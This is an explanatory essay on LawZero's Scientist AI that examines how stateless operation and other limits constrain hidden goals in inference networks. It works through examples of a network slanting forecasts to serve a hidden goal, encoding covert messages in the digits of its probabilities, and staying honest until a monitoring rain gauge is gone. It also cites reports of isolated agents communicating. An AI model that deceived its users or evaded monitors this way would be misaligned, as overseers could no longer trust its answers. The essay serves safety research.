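# Architectural constraints meant to limit internal optimization in inference networks

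## Inference networks and the worry about hidden agency

An inference network is a trained neural network that answers a question with a probability, or with samples from a probability distribution. It takes no actions, such as sending emails, running code or moving money. A user gives it a query, which consists of one self-contained question and all the relevant information, and gets an estimate back. *The Case for Scientist AI* is an introduction from LawZero, the nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. In its example, the network is given the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and outputs 0.05.

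Some proposals for safer AI centre on an inference network, most notably Bengio's Scientist AI. A capable system that pursues almost any goal has some reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, since both would help it succeed. A system that only estimates probabilities seems to have no such reason. But training produces a neural network's inner workings, and a network selected for accurate answers might still contain search or goals that nobody specified. Designers have therefore proposed limits on the network's memory, computation and outputs, along with ways of checking one network against another. How much protection these measures provide depends on what the network does when it answers and where a goal could exist inside it.

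### From wet grass to a trained network

In one example, it has rained on a lawn with probability 0.2 on any given morning, and the sprinkler has run with probability 0.3, independently of the rain. The grass is wet exactly when at least one of these has happened. There are four possible combinations of rain and sprinkler.

| Rain | Sprinkler | Grass | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | wet | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
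| yes | no | wet | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |
| no | yes | wet | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
| no | no | dry | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |

The three wet rows add up to 0.44, so P(wet) = 0.44. Somebody now looks out of the window, sees wet grass and asks whether it rained. The two rows with rain add up to 0.2, and the answer is that share of the wet total:

P(rain given wet) = 0.2 / 0.44 = 0.4545.

This is the posterior, the probability of a hypothesis after taking the data into account. It equals the prior probability of rain (0.2) times the likelihood of wet grass given rain (1, since rain always wets the grass), divided by 0.44 so that the probabilities of rain and no rain sum to 1. The wet grass more than doubles the probability of rain, but the sprinkler is still the more likely cause, at 0.3 / 0.44 = 0.68. If the person adds that the sprinkler ran, the probability of rain drops back to 0.2, because the sprinkler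 already explains the wet grass.

With two yes-or-no causes, the table has four rows. With 30 such variables it has over a billion, and with 300 it has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Shortcuts exist when the variables barely interact, as on this lawn, but not in general. Most queries also leave most variables unmentioned, and an exact answer has to sum over every combination of values those could take, which is called marginalization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which set out the Scientist AI design, also uses wet grass to make this point. Reasoning from rain to wet grass is easy, but reasoning from wet grass back to its cause means weighing snow, sleet and all their combinations, plus whatever the question left out, such as whether someone turned on a sprinkler.

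One old remedy is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves randomly among the rows and spends more time in the probable ones. It has to start again for each query, and it can get stuck in one group of plausible explanations when another lies far away. Amortized inference replaces these repeated calculations with one long period of training. In the lawn example, a program simulates 1,000 mornings from the known probabilities. Around 440 of them are wet, and on about 200 of those it rained. Given "wet", the network outputs a probability of rain, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The answer with the lowest average penalty is 200/440, or 0.4545, and training pushes the network towards it without anyone summing the table. After training, each answer takes one quick pass through the network.

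A related method, the generative flow network, trains a network to sample explanations in proportion to a score. Here the scores of the three wet rows are 0.06, 0.14 and 0.24. Each score is easy to compute, and training never requires their total, which becomes intractable on larger problems. If the training loss reaches zero, the samples follow the posterior exactly. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues cautioned that researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than the leading AI models.

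### The Scientist AI and its three pillars

The February 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories about causes and effects in proportion to their posterior probability. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability, which favours short theories. An inference machine then answers queries by averaging over the theories, whereas a conventionally trained network might settle on one.

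The lawn example shows the effect of averaging over theories. Suppose two theories are equally probable before anyone looks at the grass. In one, the sprinkler works as described above, and in the other, it is broken and never runs. If it works, the probability of wet grass is 0.44, and the probability of rain given wet grass is 0.4545. If it is broken, the probability of wet grass is 0.2, and wet grass means it certainly rained. Seeing wet grass shifts the weights of the theories from one half each to 0.6875 and 0.3125, so the averaged probability of rain is 0.625. A network that used only one theory would answer 0.4545 or 1, and neither answer would reflect the uncertainty about the sprinkler. Averaging matters more when one of two equally good theories predicts that an action will do serious harm.

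*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) restated the design as a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator. The generator proposes hypotheses, arguments and explanations. The estimator assigns probabilities to statements, including those the generator proposes. These names fit every version of the design. The generator corresponds to the world model of 2025, and the estimator to the inference machine. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the most formal treatment so far, calls them the Explainer and the Predictor.

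The 2025 paper called for both parts to handle uncertainty in the same correct, Bayesian way. Fornasiere and colleagues relax this requirement for the generator, which may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments as long as the estimator can judge them neutrally. Any goal-directed behaviour the whole system needs goes into the scaffold, the ordinary program code around the network, where people can read it. The safety of the design therefore depends mostly on the estimator.

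The claim that the estimator is not an agent depends on an account of agency with three pillars, which are affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and execute code. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it picks moves that lead to wins over moves that lead to losses. A classifier trained with the logarithmic penalty above is not, though it would acquire a preference of sorts if its designers gave one class double weight. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. All three pillars come in degrees, and the Scientist AI is meant to have plenty of intelligence, very few affordances and no goals.

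In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that the dangers they had in mind require all three pillars, so removing any one would deal with most risks of losing control. They constrained two for redundancy. The 2026 restatement claims only that removing a pillar substantially reduces the risk. The two constrained pillars differ in how easily an outsider could inspect them. Anyone who reads the scaffold can check what the network is able to output, but a preference would sit somewhere in the weights, and there is no comparable way to inspect them for it.

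### Search within a query, goals across queries

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard terms for this worry. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible weights for ones with a low loss. Sometimes the trained network also runs such a search, which makes it a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer.

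Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does no searching itself, since its designer did that. Correct answers therefore don't show whether a network is an optimizer. A network that returns 0.4545 for the wet lawn may have stored the number, may compute the ratio, or may search through explanations one by one.

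A low training loss also does not determine what a learned optimizer searches for. In an example from the same paper, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and its behavior in the training mazes would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may navigate competently to the wrong target.

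Hidden agency is goal-directed behaviour inside a network that its designers did not specify and its answers do not reveal. It overlaps with learned optimization but is not the same thing. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system coherent objectives, though they concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

The risk from search inside an inference network depends largely on how far the search reaches. A network asked why a lawn is wet, with 300 possible causes, might well search through them by considering a burst pipe, comparing it with the evidence, rejecting it, and then considering dew. It judges each explanation by how well it fits the evidence in that one query, and the search ends when the network answers. This kind of search is useful and mostly harmless. The Scientist AI has machinery for it, since the generator can propose explanations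 while answering a query and the estimator can average over them.

A network's errors could instead serve an outcome in the world, such as more watering of lawns. Such a network would give a slightly low probability of rain whenever the person asking was about to decide whether to turn on the sprinkler. No single answer would look wrong, and the effect would exist only because the answers to many separate queries erred in the same direction, each adjusted to its circumstances. The constraints are meant to prevent this kind of goal, which extends across queries. Bengio and his co-authors argued in 2025 that an agent needs a persistent state to keep track of its goal, so they deny the network a memory. A limit on computation is less selective, because it restricts the useful search for causes along with any search on behalf of a hidden goal.

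The distinction is weaker when enough depends on a single answer, such as whether a dam will hold, because one bad estimate in the service of a goal would be enough to cause harm. The formal safety argument that Bengio and colleagues gave in 2026 concerns harms that are unlikely to follow from a single mistaken prediction and that require either many deviations from the posterior or very large ones. It covers scenarios in which a system gradually escapes human control, but offers less reassurance to someone relying on one high-stakes answer.

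### Why a good training objective does not settle the matter

Choosing the right loss might address these worries. Write P for the exact posterior and Q for the network's answers. The 2026 paper requires a loss J such that J(P) = 0 and J(Q) > 0 for every Q that differs from P on any query. The prior and data fix P's answer to each query, so a network that reached zero loss could not slant its answers, strategically or otherwise.

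Even this ideal leaves some answers undetermined. On this lawn, the grass cannot be dry if it rained, so the formula gives 0/0 for the probability that the sprinkler ran given rain and dry grass, and any answer satisfies the objective. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that a hidden agent could exploit this freedom, and they proposed excluding inconsistent questions. They also considered the possibility that the posterior itself gives weight to theories that contain hidden agendas. They answered that an agenda takes extra bits to describe, and that just 10 extra bits cut a theory's prior by a factor of 1,024. This argument seems right as far as it goes, though they also call for more research on the threat.

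The larger problem is that no real network reaches zero loss. In the wet lawn example, answering either 0.4645 or 0.4445 instead of 0.4545 raises the expected penalty by about 0.0002. Two networks could both be off by 0.01 on every query, one with random errors and the other with errors that go up or down depending on what the person asking will do next. Their losses would be nearly identical, so training on the loss alone would barely favor the harmless one.

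Bengio and colleagues recognise this in their 2026 paper. They sort networks into bands of similar loss and ask how many in each band have errors that line up to cause harm. They argue that such networks are rare and that training does not favour them, though they rely more on argument than on measurement for both claims. They also show that safety follows in the limit of unlimited computation, provided that the exact posterior is safe when deployed behind a check for harmful outputs. This result leaves open whether training passes through dangerous networks before reaching that limit, which matters because any network people actually use will have stopped short of it.

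Fornasiere and colleagues describe the same gap. Training starts from random weights and heads towards an idealized, disinterested scientist, neither of which has coherent goals, but the network might pick up goals along the way as it becomes capable. Their main safeguard is consequence invariance, a property of training under which no training signal depends on what happens in the world because of the network's answers. This removes a reason for goals to form but does not rule out their forming by accident. The 2026 safety paper still lists the concern that the estimator's weights could contain an optimizer that gives coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

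### Five constraints

So designers do not rely on the objective alone. They add constraints on how the network runs and on what surrounds it:

1. Under stateless operation, each answer depends only on the fixed weights and the present query, so the network carries no notes from one query to the next.
2. A limit on computation caps the work the network can do before it has to answer.
3. Narrow outputs confine it to a probability or a short answer, which leaves little room for persuasion or for instructions.
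4. An ensemble puts the same query to several separately trained networks, in the hope that a goal which one training run happened to produce will show up as disagreement.
5. A check between generator and estimator lets one component propose hypotheses freely while another decides how probable they are.

Each constraint raises the questions of how much hidden agency it limits and how much it reduces capability. The second question matters as much as the first. The Scientist AI is meant to speed up research and guard against powerful AI agents, and in 2025 its designers held that a guard must be at least as cognitively capable as the system it watches. A constraint that makes the estimator much weaker could therefore defeat the purpose of building it. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the system as still under construction, with tests of each component at increasing scales,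 so for now much of the evidence on both questions must come from other kinds of network.

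## Answering each query from a fresh state

Stateless operation is the easiest of the five constraints to write down and probably the easiest to check. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues required the Scientist AI to act as a fresh instance on every call, so that identical queries get identical answers regardless of what anyone asked in between. The network may still loop over a long query and carry intermediate results forward, but it starts the next query from the same blank state.

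In symbols, a stateless network computes

y = f(weights, x),

where x is the query and y is the answer. A network with persistent memory computes

y, h′ = f(weights, x, h),

where h is what it has stored so far and h′ is what it stores for next time. Given the wet lawn twice, the stateless network returns 0.4545 twice. The network with memory could return 0.4545 on Monday and 0.4445 on Tuesday because of something in h, and nobody who read only the two queries could tell why.

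*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) draws a similar distinction between kinds of oracle, meaning systems that a program can query. A stationary oracle always draws its response to a given query from the same probability distribution. If an oracle keeps hidden state between calls, the distribution for the same query can change. Wang's definition fits the Scientist AI slightly better than the strict rule does, because the estimator sometimes averages over explanations that the generator samples at random. Two runs of the same query might then return 0.45 and 0.46 even without memory, unless the scaffold also fixes the random numbers.

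Resetting a question-answering system is an older idea. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analysed ways to control an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, including resetting it between questions. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a strict version, in which the AI can only answer yes or no and returns to its starting state after every answer. Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, asked whether an AI with goals at odds with human values could get around even these restrictions. This older work mostly concerned a finished superintelligence that already had goals, which the reset was meant to restrain. Bengio and his co-authors hope that their network will never acquire such goals. They think a persistent state is one place where a hidden goal could develop, so the reset could also help prevent one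 from forming.

### What a reset removes

A stateless network keeps nothing from a query once it has answered. A network with memory that skewed its rain forecasts to make people water their lawns more could work out part of a plan during one query, store it and resume during the next. It could track its own situation, such as which users follow its advice and which have started to check it. It could also leave messages for later calls, such as a reminder that it gave a particular user a particular false answer.

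Losing the messages matters because a long deception requires keeping track of what has been claimed. Bengio and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that a dangerous estimator's many wrong judgements would have to be consistent with one another and with whatever cover story explains them. A stateless estimator would have to reproduce that consistency every time, using only its weights and the query. The paper nevertheless lists statelessness only as a further mitigation, and its main argument rests on how training works.

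A network may retain some knowledge about itself after a reset. Its training data may include articles about the Scientist AI, and what it learned from them stays in the weights. The reset removes only more recent information: who is asking today, what they did with yesterday's answer, and whether anyone has become suspicious.

Starting fresh also helps people supervise the system, because any information about the present case has to enter through the query, where they can read it. But Wang shows that an oracle able to retain intermediate results can do some tasks more efficiently than a stationary one, which needs the same material sent again on each call. A network that cannot build on its earlier results is also less useful for science.

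Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave a reason to think that memory affects whether a learned optimizer forms at all. Search takes time, so training favors faster methods in a network that must finish all its computation before it answers. This effect is weaker if the network can store intermediate results. If a search takes 1,000 steps and the network can do 100 steps per answer, a network with memory can spread the search over ten answers, while a stateless network is limited to a shorter search or a rule of thumb. Memory therefore widens the range of algorithms that training can find, and some of the additional ones are optimizers.

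This is a theoretical argument, and Hubinger and his co-authors chose not to test it on the systems of the time. It only partly supports a reset between queries. Their simplest example of stored state is a recurrent network, which passes results from one step to the next, and the Scientist AI allows this within a query. The reset excludes only their more extreme case, a network that stores information across separate episodes. The reset also has to apply during training, because that is when the algorithm forms. If developers trained a network with a memory and removed the memory afterwards, any optimizer it had helped to form might remain.

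Something close to storage across episodes, which Hubinger and colleagues called completely hypothetical in 2019, is now common. *PromptPET* (2026), a paper on protecting private details in prompts, lists ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among the systems that retain information from earlier interactions. This memory usually sits outside the network. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, a language model starts every call from scratch, with only the text it is given. The surrounding software, or scaffold, stores notes and copies the relevant ones into that text. Most current language models are therefore already stateless in the sense of the first formula, and designers have to decide whether the scaffold should give them a memory.

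Leaving out memory also helps against ordinary mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems with persistent state, observes that an assistant that forgets can be wrong without the error lasting. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes how an agent with memory can make a temporary failure permanent by storing something from a passing interaction and later reusing it as if it were legitimate knowledge. This is perhaps the least speculative reason for resets, because it doesn't depend on the agent having a hidden goal.

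### What still passes between queries

The weights are the most important thing that survives a reset. Every call uses the same ones, so a rule for skewing rain forecasts would operate in every call. If a thousand copies ran at once, their errors would be correlated even without any contact between them, so blocking communication between calls doesn't prevent this kind of coordination. Statelessness does prevent the copies from revising the rule. With frozen weights, the rule can respond only to what appears in the query.

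In 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that a hidden agent could try to rebuild a persistent state by working out its situation from details in the query. A date narrows down how long the system has been in use. A user's name, a mention of tomorrow's meeting or a complaint about an earlier forecast gives further information about its situation.

Some of those details may be the network's own earlier answers. A researcher who asks about a hypothesis today may paste the reply into a longer query tomorrow, and the reply then carries information from one call to the next, as h would. Even a single probability can carry a hidden message. If the correct answer is 0.4545, a network can return anything from 0.4540 to 0.4549 at an expected penalty of at most about half a millionth. Choosing among ten final digits conveys log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Twenty such answers in one later query would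 convey 66 bits, enough for a short word. The earlier and later calls could use the same code without arranging it in advance, since they run on the same weights. But training doesn't reward developing such a code, so it would have to arise by accident.

Bengio and his co-authors say one could turn the system into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into its next query. They want to avoid this whenever the Scientist AI is supposed to be purely non-agentic. A slower feedback loop runs through the training data. An answer affects what people do, somebody records the result, and the record enters the next training set. The 2026 paper allows developers to add observed consequences as ordinary data for a later training run, but not to feed them back into the current one. Training would therefore not reward the current network for trying to influence its successor's data,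 though the attempt could still have an effect.

A deployed system comes with logs, caches and files. In Wang's framework, an oracle can be non-stationary even without a hidden state if it has access to surroundings that change in ways the query does not describe. A network effectively has a memory if it can read a file that contains its earlier outputs. Isolation can also fail in practice. METR, an outside evaluator, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. Bengio argues in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents with overlapping goals have an incentive to communicate. An inference network is easier to isolate because it has no tools and can write only its answer. The scaffold, which people can read, determines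 whether that answer reaches a later call.

### Long-run strategies in learners without memory

Experiments on much simpler systems show how a strategy that improves results over time can end up in the weights. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can improve their scores in two ways. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can get better at predicting, or it can change its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict. It has an incentive to change the audience even if nobody intended that. The paper calls this incentive hidden when a learner behaves as though it were not there, and investigates which training methods lead learners to act on it.

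The first test is a prediction problem. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, and its loss is the total squared error. The intended prediction is 0 for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second has no variance at the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. Suppose both variances are normally 1. Predicting 0 for both gives an average loss of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the first number raises its average squared error to about 1.25 but, from the next step on, reduces the second's to 0. The manipulative learner's average loss is then about 1.25 per step, so it does better by making a deliberately bad prediction.

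Ordinary gradient descent almost never found this trick, since each update responds only to the current loss. Adding population-based training changed the results, even though the loss function stayed the same. This method runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. Learners that had made their own future easier scored well and were copied.

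A second test bears more directly on memory. The learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting adds 0.5 to the current move's reward and subtracts 1 from the next one's. A learner that defects forever gets −0.5 per move, while one that cooperates forever gets 0. The researchers trained the learner on its immediate reward alone, so the intended behaviour was to defect. The learner is a single adjustable number that sets its probability of defecting. It receives no observations and has no memory.

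Without the outer layer of selection, the learners defected as intended. With population-based training, tested on populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, they often learned to cooperate with their future selves, particularly when the population was large and the intervals between selections were short. Cooperation appeared even when selection took place after every move, which made its time horizon no longer than the learners' own. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happens because a learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating on the previous move, which puts it in the higher-reward row of the table.

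The same correlation caused trouble without any outer selection. In Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, 10 of 30 runs ended up cooperating most of the time. However, these runs started artificially, with one invented bad experience of defecting and the previous move set to "cooperate". Without a start of this kind, the algorithm always learned to defect.

Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes the next step easier, the benefit goes to whichever learner enters that copy next, so the first learner gains no advantage in selection. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every move, where cooperation still reached up to 20%.

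Context swapping failed in a more realistic test, a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increases their interest in its topic, and readers who like what they see come back more often. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also made the readers' interests and the mix of readers drift faster. For a given accuracy, it produced more drift than ordinary training only among learners that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly good before it responds to the incentive. Context swapping made no noticeable difference to the drift. The researchers think it suits this setting badly because the copies of the news service diverge, so the best behaviour differs between them.

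These are toy systems, and the news simulation has audience drift built in. Still, the prisoner's dilemma learner is about as stateless as a system can be, and selection gave it a strategy that benefits it only over multiple moves. Resetting an inference network would offer little protection if its developers chose among trained versions by how accurate each version's forecasts proved after release. The 2026 paper forbids this and requires developers to choose using fixed data. The experiments by Krueger and his co-authors are a good reason for that rule, and for treating consequence invariance as more important than the absence of memory.

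### When the query takes the place of memory

A stateless network that can observe its situation can do much more than the prisoner's dilemma learner, which could observe nothing, and this is the most serious objection to relying on resets. The usual mathematical model of decisions over time is the Markov decision process. In the ordinary case, with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards, a standard result is that some optimal policy depends only on the current observation if each observation contains everything about the present that affects the future. Anything the system might have remembered would be either already visible or irrelevant. A stateless network could therefore pursue a long-run goal as effectively as one with memory, provided that each query describes enough of the situation.

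For example, suppose a homeowner asks the network every morning for the probability of rain and pastes in a list of the garden equipment. The network has a hidden goal of getting the lawn watered, and it gains one unit each time a slanted forecast leads the homeowner to run the sprinkler unnecessarily. The garden starts with a rain gauge. For simplicity, assume that the gauge always exposes a slanted forecast, and that the homeowner then never consults the network again. After each honest forecast, there is a 10% chance that the homeowner decides to get rid of the gauge. Once the gauge is gone, nobody notices slanted forecasts. Each morning counts for 1% less than the one before.

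With the gauge gone, slanting every morning is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 units. With the gauge in place, slanting immediately is worth 1 unit. Waiting honestly for the gauge to go is worth V, where

V = 0.99 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × V),

which gives V ≈ 91. The best policy is to answer honestly if the list includes a rain gauge and to slant the answer if it does not. It looks like a patient scheme, but it amounts to a rule with two cases and uses no memory. The garden itself records how far the scheme has got.

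If the homeowner leaves out the equipment list, every query is the same. A stateless network that gives identical answers to identical queries can then either slant every forecast, which is worth 1 unit, or slant none, which is worth 0. Slanting at random on about a quarter of mornings would raise this to roughly 6, but the strict rule excludes that. A network with memory could count the queries, and its best plan is to give 23 honest forecasts and then slant the rest. That plan is worth about 72 units because the gauge has probably gone by then.

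| | Query lists the equipment | Query omits the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 91 | 1 |
| Memory | 91 | 72 |

Statelessness has no effect in the first column but accounts for nearly all of the difference in the second. A constraint on memory therefore needs a matching constraint on what goes into the query. Even a date could restore much of the value if the network could use it to work out how long the homeowner had been asking.

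Bengio and his co-authors replied in 2025 that the query should not refer to the AI itself. Where that is impossible, the query should stipulate that the AI is in a sandbox or otherwise disconnected from the world, so that the network estimates probabilities in a hypothetical setting where its answer has no effect. They would take the same approach to designing experiments, modeling the AI's computations as outside the world of the experiment.

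Leaving out references to the AI is sensible but too narrow. The network in the example needed only a rain gauge, which is not a reference to the AI. Many useful queries have the same problem. Sensor readings and inspection dates show how closely people are watching a dam, but removing them would make an estimate of whether the dam will hold less accurate. A capable network may not need an explicit reference, since the 2026 paper itself cites evidence that AI systems are getting better at detecting when someone is evaluating them.

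The stipulation helps more with an honest network than with a dishonest one. An honest estimator would accept the premise and leave its own influence out of the forecast, which addresses self-fulfilling predictions. But the rule about the rain gauge would produce the same slanted answer with or without a sentence about disconnection, and the homeowner would still read it. The stipulation might make a learned optimizer harmless if it planned as though the hypothetical were true, since its answer would then achieve nothing, but there is no particular reason to expect it to plan that way.

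The objection undermines the claim that a network without memory cannot pursue a long-run goal, but it does not show that training would produce such a rule. The network would first have to acquire the goal and a fairly accurate picture of how homeowners behave, and Bengio and his co-authors argue that this is unlikely when nothing in training rewards it. The 2026 paper is right to treat statelessness as a supporting measure.

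Its most dependable benefit may be in testing. An auditor can send the lawn query twice, with and without a rain gauge on the list. Owning a gauge has almost no bearing on whether it will rain, so a large difference between the answers would be a warning sign. A stateless network retains nothing between queries, so it cannot detect a test from a pattern across them, and the auditor can repeat the test without one trial affecting the next. Deciding what to vary is hard because a long query has too many details to test in every combination.

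## What frozen weights and no memory cost cumulative science

Researchers who run a new experiment build on what the earlier ones showed. In Bayesian terms, the posterior after one experiment becomes the prior for the next. The two theories about the lawn, that the sprinkler works and that it is broken, started at one half each and moved to 0.6875 and 0.3125 after one wet morning. Suppose the grass is wet again the next day, and that under either theory the mornings are independent. Multiplying each weight by the probability of wet grass gives

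0.6875 × 0.44 = 0.3025 and 0.3125 × 0.2 = 0.0625,

so the probability that the sprinkler works rises to 0.3025 / 0.365 = 0.83. Going back to one half and using both mornings together gives the same answer. Anyone who wrote down 0.6875 can throw away the first observation.

A stateless network with frozen weights can't store new results between queries. Its prior dates from its last training run, so someone has to include all the results so far in each new query or retrain the network. Frozen weights are normal. According to *TFGN* (2026), a paper on models that keep learning, every leading language model in use remains unchanged after its last training run. The Scientist AI is unusual because its designers also rule out the notes that other systems' scaffolds store.

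Throwing away old observations is safe only if the list of theories is complete. Suppose a neighbour suggests on the hundredth morning that a gardener waters the lawn every Sunday. The weights of the two sprinkler theories reflect how many of the first 99 mornings were wet but not which ones, so testing the neighbour's theory requires the original observations. Cumulative science therefore needs the full record as well as a running summary, and a network that rereads everything at least doesn't have to rely on an old summary.

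The restriction requires extra computation, causes mistakes on very long queries, and deprives a network of skills or concepts that it has to learn because it can't look them up.

### The cost of rereading

Suppose a research programme runs 1,000 experiments and consults the network after each one. Every result takes up 2,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The final query contains 1,000 × 2,000 = 2 million tokens, and over the whole programme the network reads

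2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) = 2,000 × 500,500 ≈ 1 billion tokens.

A system that read each result once and remembered it would read 2 million, about 1/500 as many. Doubling the number of experiments roughly quadruples the billion but only doubles the 2 million.

Most of this reading is repetition, and a provider can avoid much of the expense with a cache, which saves the intermediate results for the opening of a query and reuses them when the next query opens the same way. Caching lowers the price of an answer without changing the answer, so it is compatible with statelessness. *LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses one small language model's prices of $0.15 per million new tokens and $0.003 per million cached ones. At those prices, reading everything once would cost $0.30. The billion tokens would cost about $150 without a cache and $3.30 with one, so money is hardly an obstacle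 for written results on this scale.

The amount of data can be a problem. According to *TFGN*, models can currently take in at most 2 to 10 million tokens at once, so 1,000 experiments just fit and 10,000 might not. Raw measurements take up much more space than written results. Feuerriegel (2026) studied factory data from Bosch in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* and notes that industrial machines often produce too much sensor data for a manufacturer to keep it all and retrain on it repeatedly.

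### Using a long record accurately

A network may also make poor use of a record that fits. *LabBook* tested this with an AI agent that writes a program, receives a score for it and tries again. The agent rewrites a set of short notes every round and can retrieve up to five items from a full log of its earlier programs and results. Yuan and colleagues removed parts of this memory on nine tasks, such as packing circles into a square and routing delivery vehicles, and ran each version for 30 rounds. The scores are relative to the best version on each task.

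| What the agent could use | Average score | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and log | 0.998 | $0.140 |
| Log, with notes erased every round | 0.979 | $0.143 |
| Whole history in every query | 0.949 | $0.315 |
| Notes without the log | 0.906 | $0.148 |
| No memory | 0.873 | $0.118 |

The version that reread everything had all the facts, but it did worse than the versions that looked up a few of them and cost more than twice as much. The logs at that stage were only about 260 to 780 kilobytes, or perhaps 65,000 to 200,000 tokens, so accuracy suffered long before the 2 million tokens of the example. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a larger drop. When a long input alone replaced an active memory on a set of connected tasks spread over several sessions, the completion rate fell from over 80% to about 45%.

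The averages in the table hide large differences between tasks. One task was to place 13 points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three was as large as possible. The full system reached 0.945, while the version without memory stalled near 0.633. Other research agents show similar weaknesses. *InternAgent-1.5* (2026) reports that an agent without memory of its current task made irregular progress or none, and often returned to strategies that had already failed.

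These agents were looking for one good solution, which is different from estimating a probability. An agent can ignore most of its failures once it has found a program worth improving. A posterior depends on all the evidence, so a selective lookup can distort it. For example, if a query about the lawn returns only the wet mornings, the sprinkler will look more likely to work than it should. Looking up a few items may therefore help an estimator less than it helped these agents, but nobody seems to have run the same comparison on an estimator.

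### Skills that have to be learned

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) compares a frozen model to a student who can never absorb the ideas behind an assignment. Its method, TTT-Discover, keeps training the model while it works on a single problem. A run costs about $500 and has 50 steps. In each step, the model makes 512 attempts, a program scores them, and training shifts the weights towards the best ones. The method also keeps a record of earlier solutions and starts new attempts from the promising ones.

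One test separates the effect of the record from that of learning. The task was to write a fast program for a matrix operation on a graphics processor. The best human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds.

| | No record | Record of earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Weights updated during the task | 5,274 | 1,203 |

On this task, updating the weights alone achieved almost nothing. A frozen model with good records made most of the improvement, but the model needed both the records and the weight updates to beat the best human, which was the part that mattered most for a discovery.

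A later paper, *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found that learning in the weights may not be necessary. The researchers kept the search procedures of TTT-Discover and a similar method, ThetaEvolve, but replaced the weight updates with a written memory of practical lessons and useful strategies. The frozen model with written memory scored better on all five mathematical tasks, and used 83 to 85% less computation on the three where they measured it.

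The margins are small, though. Written memory scored 0.9492 against 0.9472 for weight updates on one task, and 0.380927 against 0.380932 on another, where lower is better. The scores for weight updates came from the original papers, not from new runs. In two of the comparisons, a frozen model without the written memory also slightly beat weight updates, so differences of this size could be luck. Written memory seems to have done about as well as weight updates on these tasks, and much more cheaply.

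Liu and colleagues had expected this because current models already know a lot about programming and mathematics, and need only reminders of what has worked. By the same reasoning, written memory might fail when a field develops a truly new concept, because a network could need practice using it. These experiments don't test that. There is less evidence about the size of this drawback than about the other two.

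*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a compromise in which a small model learns during the task to propose changes, and a larger frozen model turns them into complete solutions. The Scientist AI could divide the work the same way, with a generator that learns during a research project and an estimator that stays frozen. But the generator would then have both a memory and an incentive to succeed at the task, so the design would rely even more on the estimator's neutrality.

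### Retraining on vetted data

The simplest substitute for memory is to retrain the network from time to time on results that people have checked. If developers did this after every 100 experiments, the longest query would contain 200,000 tokens, and queries over the whole programme would total about 101 million tokens, a tenth of the original billion. Retraining can also teach the network new concepts, so it is the only substitute that directly addresses the loss of learned skills. Until the next round of retraining, though, the network can use new results only if they are included in the query.

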